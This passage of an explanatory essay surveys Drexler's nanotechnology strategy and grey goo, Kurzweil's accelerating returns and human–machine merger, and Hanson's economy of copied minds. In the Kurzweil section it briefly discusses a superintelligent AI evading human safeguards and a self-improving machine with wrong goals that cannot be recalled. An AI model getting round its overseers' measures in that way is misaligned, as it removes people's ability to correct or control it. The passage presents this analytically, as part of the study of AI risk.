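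In his chapters on strategy, Drexler worried most about states using these machines as instruments of power. Nuclear weapons can destroy a city but can't be used to govern it, so a conquered people can still strike or resist. Drexler thought that a state with advanced replicators and AI could seize a country and rule it or exterminate its people, however brave they were. A dictator now needs workers to produce food and soldiers to carry out orders. If machines did both, the dictator could do without most of the population. This could happen without any malfunction and without any machine having goals of its own. Even a perfect method for giving an AI its intended goals would not help if the dictator chose those goals.

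### Why not just stop?

Drexler considered several ways of avoiding these dangers and rejected most of them.

If some researchers refuse to do the work, others will. If one country bans it, a more repressive country may take the lead. A worldwide ban would be better, but Drexler saw no natural place to draw the line, because modern biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps and each step has medical or commercial uses. Inspectors would also have much more trouble finding microscopic machines or a program on somebody's computer than finding uranium and reactors. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean attacking nuclear-armed countries and then trusting the conqueror to watch the world forever.

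Drexler thought racing ahead in secret was no better. The Soviet Union would probably find out and might attack while it still could. A balance of power would be unstable because, with fast replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Sharing the technology with the Soviets might keep the two sides equal, but Drexler compared them to gunmen with weapons drawn, each of whom is safer if he shoots first.

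Drexler concluded that the democracies should stay ahead, openly and without threatening anyone, and use their lead to build a defence. Staying ahead would make them the *leading force*, his term for whoever develops assemblers first.

This part of his plan has a serious tension. Drexler said opponents would have little reason to attack if the leader respected every government's control over its own territory. But he also expected the leader to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time, and probably to use it to keep opponents from catching up. A government that learns it can never catch up may well conclude that its independence is over, whatever the leader promises. In a paper on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, the physicist Mark Gubrud argues that unilateral "peace through strength" leads towards another world war.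 He thinks assemblers will eventually require an integrated international security system. Drexler also wanted open institutions with a role for the Soviets, but he was prepared to go ahead without them.

The leading force is an alliance of governments, with voters and courts, rather than the AI of the single-agent account. If it kept every rival from catching up, it might still amount to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Hanson and Yudkowsky later argued at length about whether a leader in nanotechnology could take over the world.

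### Buying time

The leader's temporary advantage would be useful only if it bought time to prepare, and Drexler proposed several ways to use that time.

*Limited assemblers* would make only approved products. One could build houses and toothbrushes but not a bomb or a dangerous replicator, and only someone with special tools could reprogram it. Drexler hoped that these machines would make everyone rich and so weaken the pressure to release unrestricted ones. In *Engines* he allowed limited assemblers to copy themselves a fixed number of times. *Unbounding the Future*, his 1991 book with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes them as unable to copy themselves at all.

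Scientists would still need machines that could build anything, so Drexler designed a *sealed assembler laboratory*, a thumb-sized device that plugs into a computer. The work happens in a space no wider than a human hair, surrounded by sensors, an explosive charge and a shell of diamond. If anyone tries to break in, the charge vaporises the contents. A student could build a voracious replicator inside and watch it on a screen, but could never take it out.

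A great many people would still leave the sealed laboratories knowing how to design dangerous machines, and any of them who later found an unrestricted assembler could build one. Drexler accepted this risk because he expected somebody to learn how eventually, and wanted as many people as possible working on defences before then. His bet is reasonable if defence is easier than attack, but the laboratories make things worse if attack is easier.

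The defence would consist of *active shields*, automated systems that protect without threatening. Drexler gave the example of satellites that shoot at missiles only when they detect a mass launch, whichever side launched it. No general could use them to attack or to blockade space. Against replicators, an active shield would be more like an immune system, with microscopic machines that patrol for intruders and destroy them. Engineers and hobbyists would first test designs by setting attackers against defenders inside sealed laboratories.

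Drexler argued that such shields are possible because living things have defended themselves against replicators for billions of years, and because a defender can prepare in advance and draw on greater resources. But immune systems often fail, and although a species can recover from a plague that kills a third of its members, a shield against a world-eating replicator might get only one chance. His better argument is that a leader with a long head start would face only what its enemies could build in secret. But the shield then depends on the leader's dominance, so anyone who objects to that dominance needs another defence.

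### A court for facts

All of this would require governments to judge difficult technical claims, such as whether a given shield would work. Drexler thought governments judged such claims badly, through secretive committees and shouting matches in the press. He favoured a procedure he called a *fact forum*. It had been proposed by Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineer whose advice on reaching the Moon with smaller rockets had gone unanswered.

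1. Each side lists the facts it considers most important.
2. The two sides question each other in public, and a referee looks for statements that both accept.
3. A panel of experts from neighbouring fields, whom either side can reject for bias, writes up what remains in dispute and how much anyone knows about it.

The panel makes no policy recommendations and leaves those decisions to elected officials. Kantrowitz tried the procedure at Berkeley on a dispute over birth defects near Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State. Gerald Ford, Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan all endorsed a government version while running for president, but none acted on it in office.

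The forum would help most when people share a goal but disagree about how the world works. It would help less with a rival government that accepts the facts about an active shield but still doesn't want to live under one.

### A market of programs

In *Markets and Computation: Agoric Open Systems* (1988), Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed organising software as a market, another way intelligence might be spread out. "Agoric" comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace.

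In an ordinary computer, a central program decides which other programs may use the processor and memory. In an agoric system, programs own these resources and trade them. For example, a program planning a delivery route might pay one program for distances and another for the calculation, and each of those would pay for the memory and processor time it uses. If a cheaper route-finder appears, customers switch to it. A program with no customers runs out of money and stops. In one of the auctions that Miller and Drexler designed, a program's bid can rise the longer the program waits, so that even a poor program eventually gets its turn.

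They borrowed the reasoning from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather all the knowledge scattered through a society, but that prices let people act on it anyway. Similarly, no program in the market needs to understand the whole task. If the market could solve problems far beyond any human's ability, it would count as a superintelligence, even with no single program in charge.

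However, a program that has to negotiate a price every time it adds two numbers will spend more computation on bargaining than on arithmetic. Human economies have a similar problem, which is one reason they contain firms, where managers give orders. An agoric system could therefore develop large, centrally run programs, and one of them might come to dominate the market. Parts of the idea are now ordinary. Running a program on the Ethereum network, for example, incurs a fee for each step of computation. But developers of the most capable AI systems of the 2020s train each large network as a whole rather than growing it out of a market of small programs. Drexler returned to the organisation of AI in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*.

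### Could grey goo really eat the world?

Freitas's paper is the most careful treatment of the question. He first explains why the replicators would attack living things rather than rocks. Living matter contains energy and is about 23 percent carbon by weight, which suits diamond-like machines. Ordinary rock has very little carbon or energy.

Freitas then calculates how fast the replicators could spread if heat were no obstacle. A machine of about 70 million atoms might copy itself in 100 seconds, and at that rate its descendants could convert the biosphere in roughly two hours. But if they drifted on the wind at ten metres a second, they would take about a month to cover the globe from one starting point, or six hours from 10,000 evenly spread ones. Replicators released by accident from one laboratory would therefore spread much more slowly than those released in a planned attack. Freitas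 also thinks a replicator able to digest all kinds of living matter is very unlikely to appear by accident, because designing one would take long and deliberate effort.

The heat replicators release would warn defenders. The world's living things weigh about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, processing all of them would release 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. Freitas calculates that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he takes to be near the limit of immediate detection, would need about 20 months. Faster replicators would produce more warming and be detected sooner.

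The replicators would need roughly 20 months if they were to stay hidden, but could finish much earlier otherwise. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Peter McCluskey questioned whether all of the waste heat would slow the spread. Detection is useful only if defences are ready, and Freitas recommended developing them in advance.

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for adding numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but thought he had matched very advanced defenders against crude attackers. A system that checks every cell on the planet would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and somebody could presumably build a simple destructive replicator long before that. Yudkowsky agreed with Finney. This seems to me the strongest criticism, because we can infer little from Freitas's physical limits about whether the defenders would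 arrive before the attackers.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, raised a different problem in a widely read *Wired* article that same year, warning that a shield powerful enough to destroy replicators everywhere might itself attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Freitas and Merkle still thought countermeasures were feasible, though costly, and that giving up the technology would do more harm than good.

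Drexler later changed his emphasis. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. Small fixed machines could build larger ones until they filled a desktop factory. The factory could make the parts for another factory, but it could not move, and it would rely on people for instructions, power and purified chemicals. They found this simpler and more efficient than building with self-copying machines, so manufacturers would have no commercial reason to make grey goo.

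They did not rule out grey goo, which physics permits and somebody might build on purpose. But Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that fear of it had drawn attention away from more serious matters, including strategic competition. The revision weakened the case for fearing an accident but left the danger from states much as it was in 1986, because a factory that can't escape can still make weapons in enormous numbers.

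### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Some chemists doubted that assemblers could work. The best known was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need many fingers to control every atom around a reaction site. The fingers would be too fat to fit, since they are also made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to a finger and could not be released.

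Drexler and several colleagues replied that an assembler does not need such fingers. It would hold one reactive molecule and press it against the right spot on the workpiece, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. Ribosomes build precise structures without gripping every atom. In 1999, Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had used the tip of a microscope to pick up a single molecule of carbon monoxide and bond it to an iron atom.

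The two men argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said they need water, and that nothing working in water could make steel or a silicon chip. Drexler answered that he was proposing dry machinery that used conveyors and positioning arms, not enzymes. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as you want, and accused Drexler of frightening children.

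Smalley's objection about fingers applied to a machine that Drexler had not proposed. His later complaint was fairer, because making a single bond with laboratory equipment is much easier than building a factory that makes trillions of bonds with hardly any errors, and Drexler could not point to a working set of reactions for such a factory. The exchange had no referee or panel, so it did not produce the list of agreed facts that Drexler's fact forum was supposed to provide. In 2006, a committee of the United States National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates or range of products that such systems might achieve, and it recommended experiments.

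### How soon, and how suddenly?

Hanson accepted Drexler's physics but disputed his timing. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a 2013 post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, he called Drexler one of his heroes and said that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. But physical law determines what people can eventually build, not when. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines*, with no sign of acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go. His estimate is rough, since at a steady pace his percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years.

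Hanson objected most to the assumption that nanotechnology would arrive suddenly, which Drexler's fears about military imbalance depend on. If abilities improve gradually in many countries, no country will suddenly find that a rival has won. Hanson wrote that Drexler, in his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, gave no argument for a sudden arrival except that mature nanotechnology could do many things quickly. Jet planes can circle the world in a day or two, but this didn't allow the first industrial nation to conquer it.

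*Engines* does contain an argument of this kind. Drexler expected engineers to *design ahead*, working out detailed designs before they have the tools to build them. Finished designs would be ready when assemblers arrived, and the machines could then multiply to meet demand. This would shorten the gap between a first assembler and its products, but not the wait for the first assembler, and untested designs tend to need changes. Automated engineering is the faster route. One of Hanson's commenters made a similar point, saying that acceleration is reasonable to expect if machine intelligence does much of the research.

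So Drexler's sudden breakthrough depends on powerful AI, which in Yudkowsky's account depends on Drexler's nanotechnology. Someone who doubts both technologies can't resolve that doubt by using either one as evidence for the other.

Hanson also rejected Drexler's hope that abundance would leave nations with little to fight over. People who become much richer usually keep wanting more, and those with less energy, fewer raw materials or worse designs would still feel poor compared with their neighbours.

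As of 2026, forty years after Drexler described general-purpose assemblers, nobody has publicly demonstrated one. Researchers can fold DNA into chosen shapes and move single atoms with microscopes, and in 2013 a group led by David Leigh at the University of Manchester reported an artificial molecular machine that joined a few amino acids in order. The machine took hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds several a second. Open Philanthropy counts work such as DNA folding as nanotechnology in the broad sense, but not as atomically precise manufacturing, because it doesn't let anyone program the production of large objects.

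Drexler did better on the first step, protein design. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, and some despaired of designing new ones. Drexler replied that design might be the easier problem, since engineers could choose proteins that fold predictably and ignore the rest. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published the design of a protein with a shape unknown in nature, well before the AI program AlphaFold made accurate predictions for most natural proteins. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on protein design. The field now produces new vaccines and enzymes, but it has not led to the hard, dry machinery that Drexler expected next.

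## How was Kurzweil's merger supposed to keep humans in the picture?

Kurzweil expected humans to become the superintelligence themselves rather than be replaced by it. Microscopic devices would connect people's brains to computers, which would do more and more of their thinking, and by 2045 most of the human mind would no longer be biological. Unlike Moravec, who expected humans to retire and leave the future to robots, Kurzweil did not envision a separate race of machines taking over.

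### The law of accelerating returns

The forecast depends on Kurzweil's *law of accelerating returns*, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance speeds up the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) presents this as a feature of evolution in general. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, but by the time animals appeared, major changes took only tens of millions. Technology continues the process with faster tools, as engineers use each generation of computers to design a better one.

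No single method improves forever. Vacuum tubes got smaller and faster until they reached their limits, and then transistors replaced them. Kurzweil counts five such methods in computing, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 census to the integrated circuit. He plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that the computing speed a fixed sum of money could buy doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2000.

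The two main quantities in Kurzweil's mathematical model are V, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

1. Speed is proportional to knowledge: V = C<sub>1</sub>W.
2. Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed: dW/dt = C<sub>2</sub>V.

Together these make knowledge grow in proportion to how much already exists, as with compound interest. The result is ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time.

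Kurzweil then adds a stronger assumption. Spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, so knowledge now accumulates at a rate proportional to N times V. Suppose that at today's spending, knowledge doubles every year. Once spending has doubled, knowledge doubles every six months, and after spending doubles again, every three. This is a *double exponential*, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. (The general formula that he derives from this contains a slip. It simplifies to an exponential in t², which grows more slowly, but solving his stated assumptions does give a double exponential, and the curve he fits to the twentieth-century data is one too.)

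In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, rather than adding to it as Kurzweil assumed. If human researchers work at a steady pace, speed then grows exponentially. If computers do the research, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, then in suitable units speed follows the curve 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at a finite date. Real computers can't be infinitely fast, so the model must fail before then. But Kurzweil agreed that innovations generally multiply each other's effects, and called his own assumption conservative. A curve like Moravec's would leave people much less time to merge with machines before the machines were far ahead.

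These equations show what follows if knowledge behaves in a certain way, but they aren't evidence that it does. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The exponential growth therefore depended on adding more and more researchers, and would slow if their number stopped growing.

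Kurzweil also applied the law to progress in general, whose pace he thought was doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, though smooth doubling gives just under 15,000. Unlike the amount of computing a thousand dollars buys, progress has no unit of measurement. Lists of great inventions also tend to bunch up near the present, partly because people remember recent ones better.

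### From a scanned brain to 2045

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. By 2099, most people in the book have no permanent body, and the few who still think with neurons are called "mostly original substrate humans". In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) placed the decisive change earlier, in the 2040s. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a short press profile, mentions his forecast that computers with sophisticated emotions would demand civil rights.

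The merger would begin with brain scanning. Kurzweil estimated that matching a brain takes 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second (100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations per connection), which is 200 times Moravec's later figure. Kurzweil's 2005 book uses 10<sup>16</sup>. He knew that fast hardware wouldn't think by itself, so he wanted engineers to copy the brain's methods. They could start by slicing and imaging frozen brains. By about 2030, billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would travel through a living brain's capillaries and record it from inside.

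Kurzweil thought the brain was simple enough to copy because the human genome, once compressed, holds at most 100 million bytes. For example, the genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the pattern repeats billions of times as the brain grows. This is a good reason to think nobody needs to understand every connection separately. But a short program can produce behaviour that is very hard to understand, so the genome's size is a poor guide to how long copying the brain will take.

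The second stage is human-level AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He thought such a machine would quickly go further, because machines, unlike people, can copy skills directly from each other. His company spent years training one computer to recognise speech, and other computers could then load the result in seconds.

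The third stage puts nanobots in the brain permanently. They would sit beside the nerves that carry signals from the senses. They would create a virtual world by blocking the real signals and substituting others, and end it by stopping. Later they would supplement the brain's hundred trillion slow connections with fast artificial ones, link one brain to another, and let people download skills. Kurzweil preferred nanobots to surgical implants because they could enter through the bloodstream, reach billions of places at once, and leave if their owner changed her mind.

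Kurzweil expected the nonbiological part of people's thinking to begin to predominate by the end of the 2030s. He dated the Singularity with a calculation. All human brains together perform about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power, and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computers. The computers built in one year would be a billion times as powerful as all the human brains of 2005.

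Kurzweil's 2045 date is very sensitive to the growth rate, and ordinary exponential growth isn't fast enough to meet it. He expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second by the early 2030s. Getting from there to 10<sup>26</sup> by 2045 takes thirty doublings, or one about every five months. (He thought special-purpose chips and borrowed computing might already give 10<sup>20</sup> by then, in which case one every eight months would be enough.) With one doubling a year, the same growth would take until the early 2060s, and with one every two years, until the 2090s.

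### Viruses, nanobots and AI

Kurzweil, though famous as an optimist, devoted a long chapter of his 2005 book to technologies that could kill everyone. He expected them to arrive one after another, and most of his defences against the dangers of one came from the next.

The first danger was an engineered virus that spreads easily, stays hidden for a long time and kills nearly everybody it infects. Kurzweil wanted governments to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, approve medicines faster, and test random blood samples around the world for unknown germs. He took some comfort from the SARS outbreak of 2003, when researchers sequenced the virus in 31 days, compared with 15 years for HIV. He expected nanobots to end the danger during the 2020s, but none were available during the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists designed vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, but testing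 took most of a year and millions of people died.

Nanobots would bring their own danger, and Kurzweil described a worse version of Drexler's runaway replicators. An attacker would first spread them thinly around the world over several weeks, while they used only one in every thousand trillion carbon atoms in living things. Then they would all start copying themselves where they were. At 100 seconds per copy, they would consume the biosphere in about fifty doublings, or less than an hour and a half. Defenders would have less time to respond than if the nanobots had to spread around the globe during the attack. The calculation leaves out the heat and energy limits that Freitas examined.

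One defence is a *broadcast architecture*, in which replicators must get their instructions from a secure central computer instead of carrying their own. Kurzweil admitted that a determined attacker could get round this, so he also wanted police nanobots spread through the environment. He thought these would eventually need to copy themselves too. In one of the book's imaginary dialogues, Charles Darwin asks what happens if a hacker reprograms them to multiply without end, and Kurzweil replies that people will have to be careful about that.

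Kurzweil expected powerful AI to keep the police nanobots ahead of the attackers. But no later technology could then defend people against the AI, a problem he discussed in only a few paragraphs. He cited Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI and agreed that nobody could recall a self-improving machine with the wrong goals. He thought any safeguard would fail, however, because a greater intelligence will always find a way round a lesser one's measures. His strategy was for society to practise tolerance and respect for knowledge, and for AI to develop in small steps on an open market, where people would accept or reject each product. He expected AI to then reflect human values "because it will be us", though he conceded that this was vague.

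### Joy's alarm and Hibbard's question

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm about these technologies to meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil had just finished *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and gave him a draft. Joy mainly argued that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large organisations, while the new technologies mostly need knowledge, and their products can copy themselves. He proposed *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He also doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be human in any sense we understand.

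Kurzweil defended Joy's view that the dangers were real, and often spent more of their public debates on this than on the benefits, but he objected to a ban as the remedy. Like Drexler, he saw no natural place to draw a line, so he thought a ban would have to cover nearly all technology, which only a worldwide totalitarian government could attempt. Research would continue in secret, and the responsible people who might have built defences would lack the tools. Patients would also keep dying of diseases that the banned research could have cured.

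Kurzweil's and Joy's views were closer than their reputations suggest. Kurzweil supported narrow limits, including a ban on replicators that can survive in the wild, with exceptions for a future immune system and for space probes. Kurzweil reports that Joy later told him he had never meant that whole fields should be given up.

Kurzweil's main evidence that defence can keep up was computer viruses, which a largely unregulated industry had kept to the level of a nuisance. He argued that people would respond much more strongly to something deadly. But programmers survive a computer virus and can write a fix afterwards, and Kurzweil accepted elsewhere in the chapter that trial and error won't work for dangers that could end humanity.

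Bill Hibbard, who had proposed AI that learns from human happiness, thought Kurzweil took AI too lightly. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) answers the claim that AI "will be us" by asking which of us it will be. He expected the rich and powerful to improve their minds first, and everyone else later if the powerful allowed it. People could end up further apart in intelligence than humans and their pets are now, with their competitive instincts intact. He added that people like us also build and control nuclear weapons, but nobody concludes that an open market should handle them. Hibbard noted that Kurzweil and Joy had just argued together in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus.

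Hibbard also disputed the argument that a greater intelligence will always escape, since it would have to want to. Engineers could try to build an AI with no wish to get round its safeguards, and use such machines to detect others that had one. His logic is right, although nobody in 2005 knew how to reliably build an AI without that wish. Kurzweil treated the problem as hopeless, but he had insisted on solving equally difficult problems posed by viruses and nanobots because failure would be a catastrophe.

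### Is merging a real alternative?

By Kurzweil's own figures, the biological part of a merged mind soon becomes negligible. The brain stays at about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, however large the nonbiological part grows. If that part is a billion times as large, the brain's share of the thinking is equivalent to two and a half seconds in a life of eighty years.

This didn't trouble Kurzweil, who, like Moravec, thought a person was a pattern that can survive a change of material. He pointed out that the body constantly replaces its own material. He also thought that what makes us human is our ability to go beyond our limits. He even counted purely nonbiological intelligence as human, because human civilisation would produce it and would partly model it on the brain. That definition is too broad, because Yudkowsky's machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces would also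 be a product of human civilisation and could have learned a good deal from studying brains.

A better defence is that the biological brain could do a small share of the thinking and still keep much of the control. The hypothalamus, an almond-sized part of the brain, helps to make people hungry, and the much larger cortex works out how to get food. In a merged mind, the biological brain might likewise choose the goals while the machine part plans how to reach them. But the machine part would then have to keep serving the biological brain while becoming vastly more capable, which is the problem of controlling a superintelligence within a single mind.

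An unmerged AI would also probably come first. Kurzweil dated human-level AI to 2029 and nanobots that expand the mind to about 2030, with the nonbiological part becoming dominant only at the end of the 2030s. He complained that American regulators delayed new medical technologies by five to ten years, a delay that would presumably apply to a device inside the brain but not to a program in a data centre. Once both existed, the merged mind's neurons would slow it down. By Kurzweil's estimate, electronic circuits were already ten million times as fast as neurons in 2001, so anyone who wanted speed would prefer an AI without neurons.

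Kurzweil expected strong AI to come from many separate projects and to become part of ordinary life as it improved, so no lone machine would suddenly take over. This is a serious objection to the single-agent account, but the spread of AI through society doesn't make it "us", because a program can run a bank or a power grid without being connected to anybody's brain.

Merging could still come first if AI stalled near the human level for a few decades, or if governments held it back while doctors perfected the implants. Kurzweil's law makes such a stall unlikely, and he opposed broad government restraint.

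Kurzweil expected people who refused to merge to live comfortably. In his 2001 essay, the new intelligences seem to such people like "transcendent servants", and looking after them takes up only a trivial part of the servants' minds. This resembles Moravec's pension, but without the laws and taxes that were supposed to support it.

### How accurate was he?

In 2010, Kurzweil graded 147 forecasts for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 127 of them, or 86 percent, as entirely or essentially correct, and three as wrong.

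Other graders have given Kurzweil lower marks. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers judge the forecasts for 2009, and fewer than half of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true." When he repeated the exercise for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of the forecasts plainly false. In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu compared several futurists and put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7 percent.

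The scores differ so much partly because it isn't obvious what counts as correct. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil wrote that by about 2010 displays would be built into eyeglasses and contact lenses. A generous grader could give him credit for laboratory prototypes. A grader who expected the glasses to be in common use would mark the forecast wrong, since companies were still trying to create a mass market for them in the mid-2020s.

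His hardware forecasts are easier to check. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second by about 2023. The 2025 home graphics card that nearly matched Moravec's forecast gives about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> per $1,000, or 1/400 of what Kurzweil predicted. Counting the very low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use reduces the shortfall to a factor of between 10 and 30. The price of computing fell quickly, but the decline did not accelerate as his forecast for 2045 required.

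He did much better on software. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people would then have them read all the world's literature. By 2020, companies were training language models on enormous collections of text. He was less accurate about where the software would come from, since these models owe little to detailed brain scans. In 1999, few AI researchers took his date of 2029 seriously, but several heads of AI companies have since given dates at least as early.

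### The 2024 book and the state of brain implants

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predicted dates of 2029 and 2045. He still expected nanobots to connect the outer layers of the brain to remote computers during the 2030s, but he now predicted that human intelligence would expand millions of times rather than a billionfold. He cited recent language models as evidence for his predictions. He also discussed the dangers of AI more fully, distinguishing deliberate misuse from cases where programmers specify the wrong goal or the system learns a different one. In 2005 he had thought no purely technical strategy could work, but he now discussed technical proposals for supervising machines more capable than their supervisors.

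Brain implants are much further behind. Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, put its first device in a human in January 2024 and had implanted about twenty by early 2026. The device has about a thousand electrodes and lets paralysed people move a cursor by thinking, at close to the speed of someone using a mouse. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis reported that a man who could no longer speak clearly had used 256 implanted electrodes to produce sentences with about 97 percent of the words correct. These devices help patients a great deal, but they mostly restore lost abilities, and none makes a healthy person more intelligent.

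Brain scanning also has a long way to go. In 2024, scientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

Kurzweil's nanobots would need to reach billions of places in the brain, about a million times as many as Neuralink's electrodes do. That increase is about twenty doublings, which would take twenty years at one doubling a year. But the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, the increase would take about 140 years. Powerful AI might greatly speed up the work, but then the AI would have arrived before the merger.

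## How would Hanson's economy of copied minds work?

Hanson expected people to copy brains before they could design minds, and he expected the copies to take over most work. A copy of a trained adult can start a job as soon as it is switched on, so the number of workers could grow as fast as factories could build computers. Wages would then fall to roughly the cost of running a copy, even as the economy grew much faster than it ever has. Kurzweil also wanted to scan brains, but so that engineers could learn the brain's methods and build something better. Hanson thought the copying could succeed even if nobody learned those methods.

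### Copying without understanding

*If Uploads Come First* compares uploading a mind to porting software. Hanson expected computers to become as powerful as brains long before anyone knew how to write a mind for them, but every brain already contains a working program that could be ported.

In a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson said that porting a human mind to a computer would require a great deal of fast parallel computing, a scanner that can record a brain's structure and chemistry in fine detail, and a model of each type of brain cell that predicts what signals it will send, given the signals it receives. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that people have already built working replacements for some of the organs that exchange signals with the brain. A cochlear implant, for example, lets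 deaf people hear by sending usable signals to the auditory nerve, and its designers didn't need a theory of how the brain understands speech.

Hanson argued that a good enough model of the brain's parts must exist, because physics is local and brains tolerate small disturbances. A person with a slight fever is still the same person, so the exact position of every molecule can't matter much. But this doesn't show which details do matter, and Hanson admitted that the right model might be hard to find. He expected most early attempts to leave out something important, such as how hormones regulate emotion, and the resulting minds to go mad or try to kill themselves.

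### A contract lawyer and her copies

Hanson's main argument in the essay is about what happens to wages once the first good copy exists. He used the example of a contract lawyer, and the numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument.

Suppose a million human lawyers draft contracts for $100,000 a year each. Clients spend $100 billion a year on contracts whatever the price, so doubling the number of lawyers halves the wage. One lawyer, Ann, has become an upload. Running a copy of her costs $10,000 a year, including repayments on the loan that bought its computer. She thinks a copy's life would be worth living if it had another $5,000 a year to spend, so the lowest income she would accept for a copy is $15,000.

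1. At a wage of $100,000, a copy of Ann would have $85,000 more than her minimum. She agrees to be copied, and a bank gladly lends the money.
2. Each new copy lowers the wage a little. Ann keeps agreeing until there are 6.7 million lawyers and the wage is $15,000.
3. Bob, another upload, drafts contracts equally well but wants only $2,000 beyond his running costs. He goes on making copies until there are 8.3 million lawyers and the wage is $12,000. Ann stops making copies, and many of hers lose their jobs to his.
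4. Computers become cheaper, and the cost of running a copy falls to $5,000. Bob makes more copies until there are 14.3 million lawyers earning $7,000 each.

No client will pay a human lawyer more for the same contract, so the human lawyers now earn $7,000 too, which isn't enough to live on. But clients get 14 times as much legal work for the same $100 billion. When a questioner at the 2012 talk asked how wages could fall while the economy boomed, Hanson answered that the number of workers rises faster than the wage falls, so total production goes up.

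Even if nearly every upload refused to be copied for low pay, a handful who accepted could fill the whole profession, unless they were few enough to agree among themselves to keep wages high. Bob doesn't need to be a lawyer at first. If the wage would repay the cost of his training, a lender can pay to train one copy and then make a million more from it.

Training can keep some wages higher for a while. A software company charges more than it costs to copy a program to recover the cost of writing it, and a family of copies with a rare skill could also charge more than the cost of copying by limiting its numbers. By 2012, Hanson expected that some people would let anyone copy them and put the copies to work for no more than the price of the hardware. Other workers could then charge extra only for what they did better than those copies. He also thought janitors would keep their jobs longer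 than programmers, since early uploads would have clumsy bodies or none.

Humans could still come out ahead if they owned something besides their ability to work. In 1994, Hanson advised readers to diversify into mutual funds and real estate, and to look for ways to sell a share of their future wages. If voters demanded help for people who hadn't done so, he preferred taxing uploads to banning them, though he found it odd that the tax would take money from a huge number of poor copies and give it to a few relatively rich humans.

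Hanson also argued against delaying uploading, because the later it starts, the cheaper computers will be and the faster the first few dozen uploads can fill every job with experienced copies before anyone else gets a chance. This argument is weaker than the one about wages. A delay also gives governments time to decide who may be copied and on what terms, and Hanson gives no reason to think that time would be worthless.

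### Which minds would spread

In the example, Bob's copies replace Ann's because he wants less. Hanson thought such competition would make natural selection a powerful influence on human values again. Selection works slowly among ordinary humans. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century and are still a tiny minority. Uploads could go through many generations in a year, and each copy would start with exactly its parent's values.

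Capable people who value life even when it is hard would spread first. Lenders would speed this up by seeking them out, since they would be the most likely to repay. But Hanson did not expect the poorest or most prolific to win in the long run. An upload that copied itself just because it liked company would waste money that a more careful family would invest. He thought selection would favour whatever habits earned the most money for buying more copies, and would gradually remove pleasures that didn't earn back what they cost.

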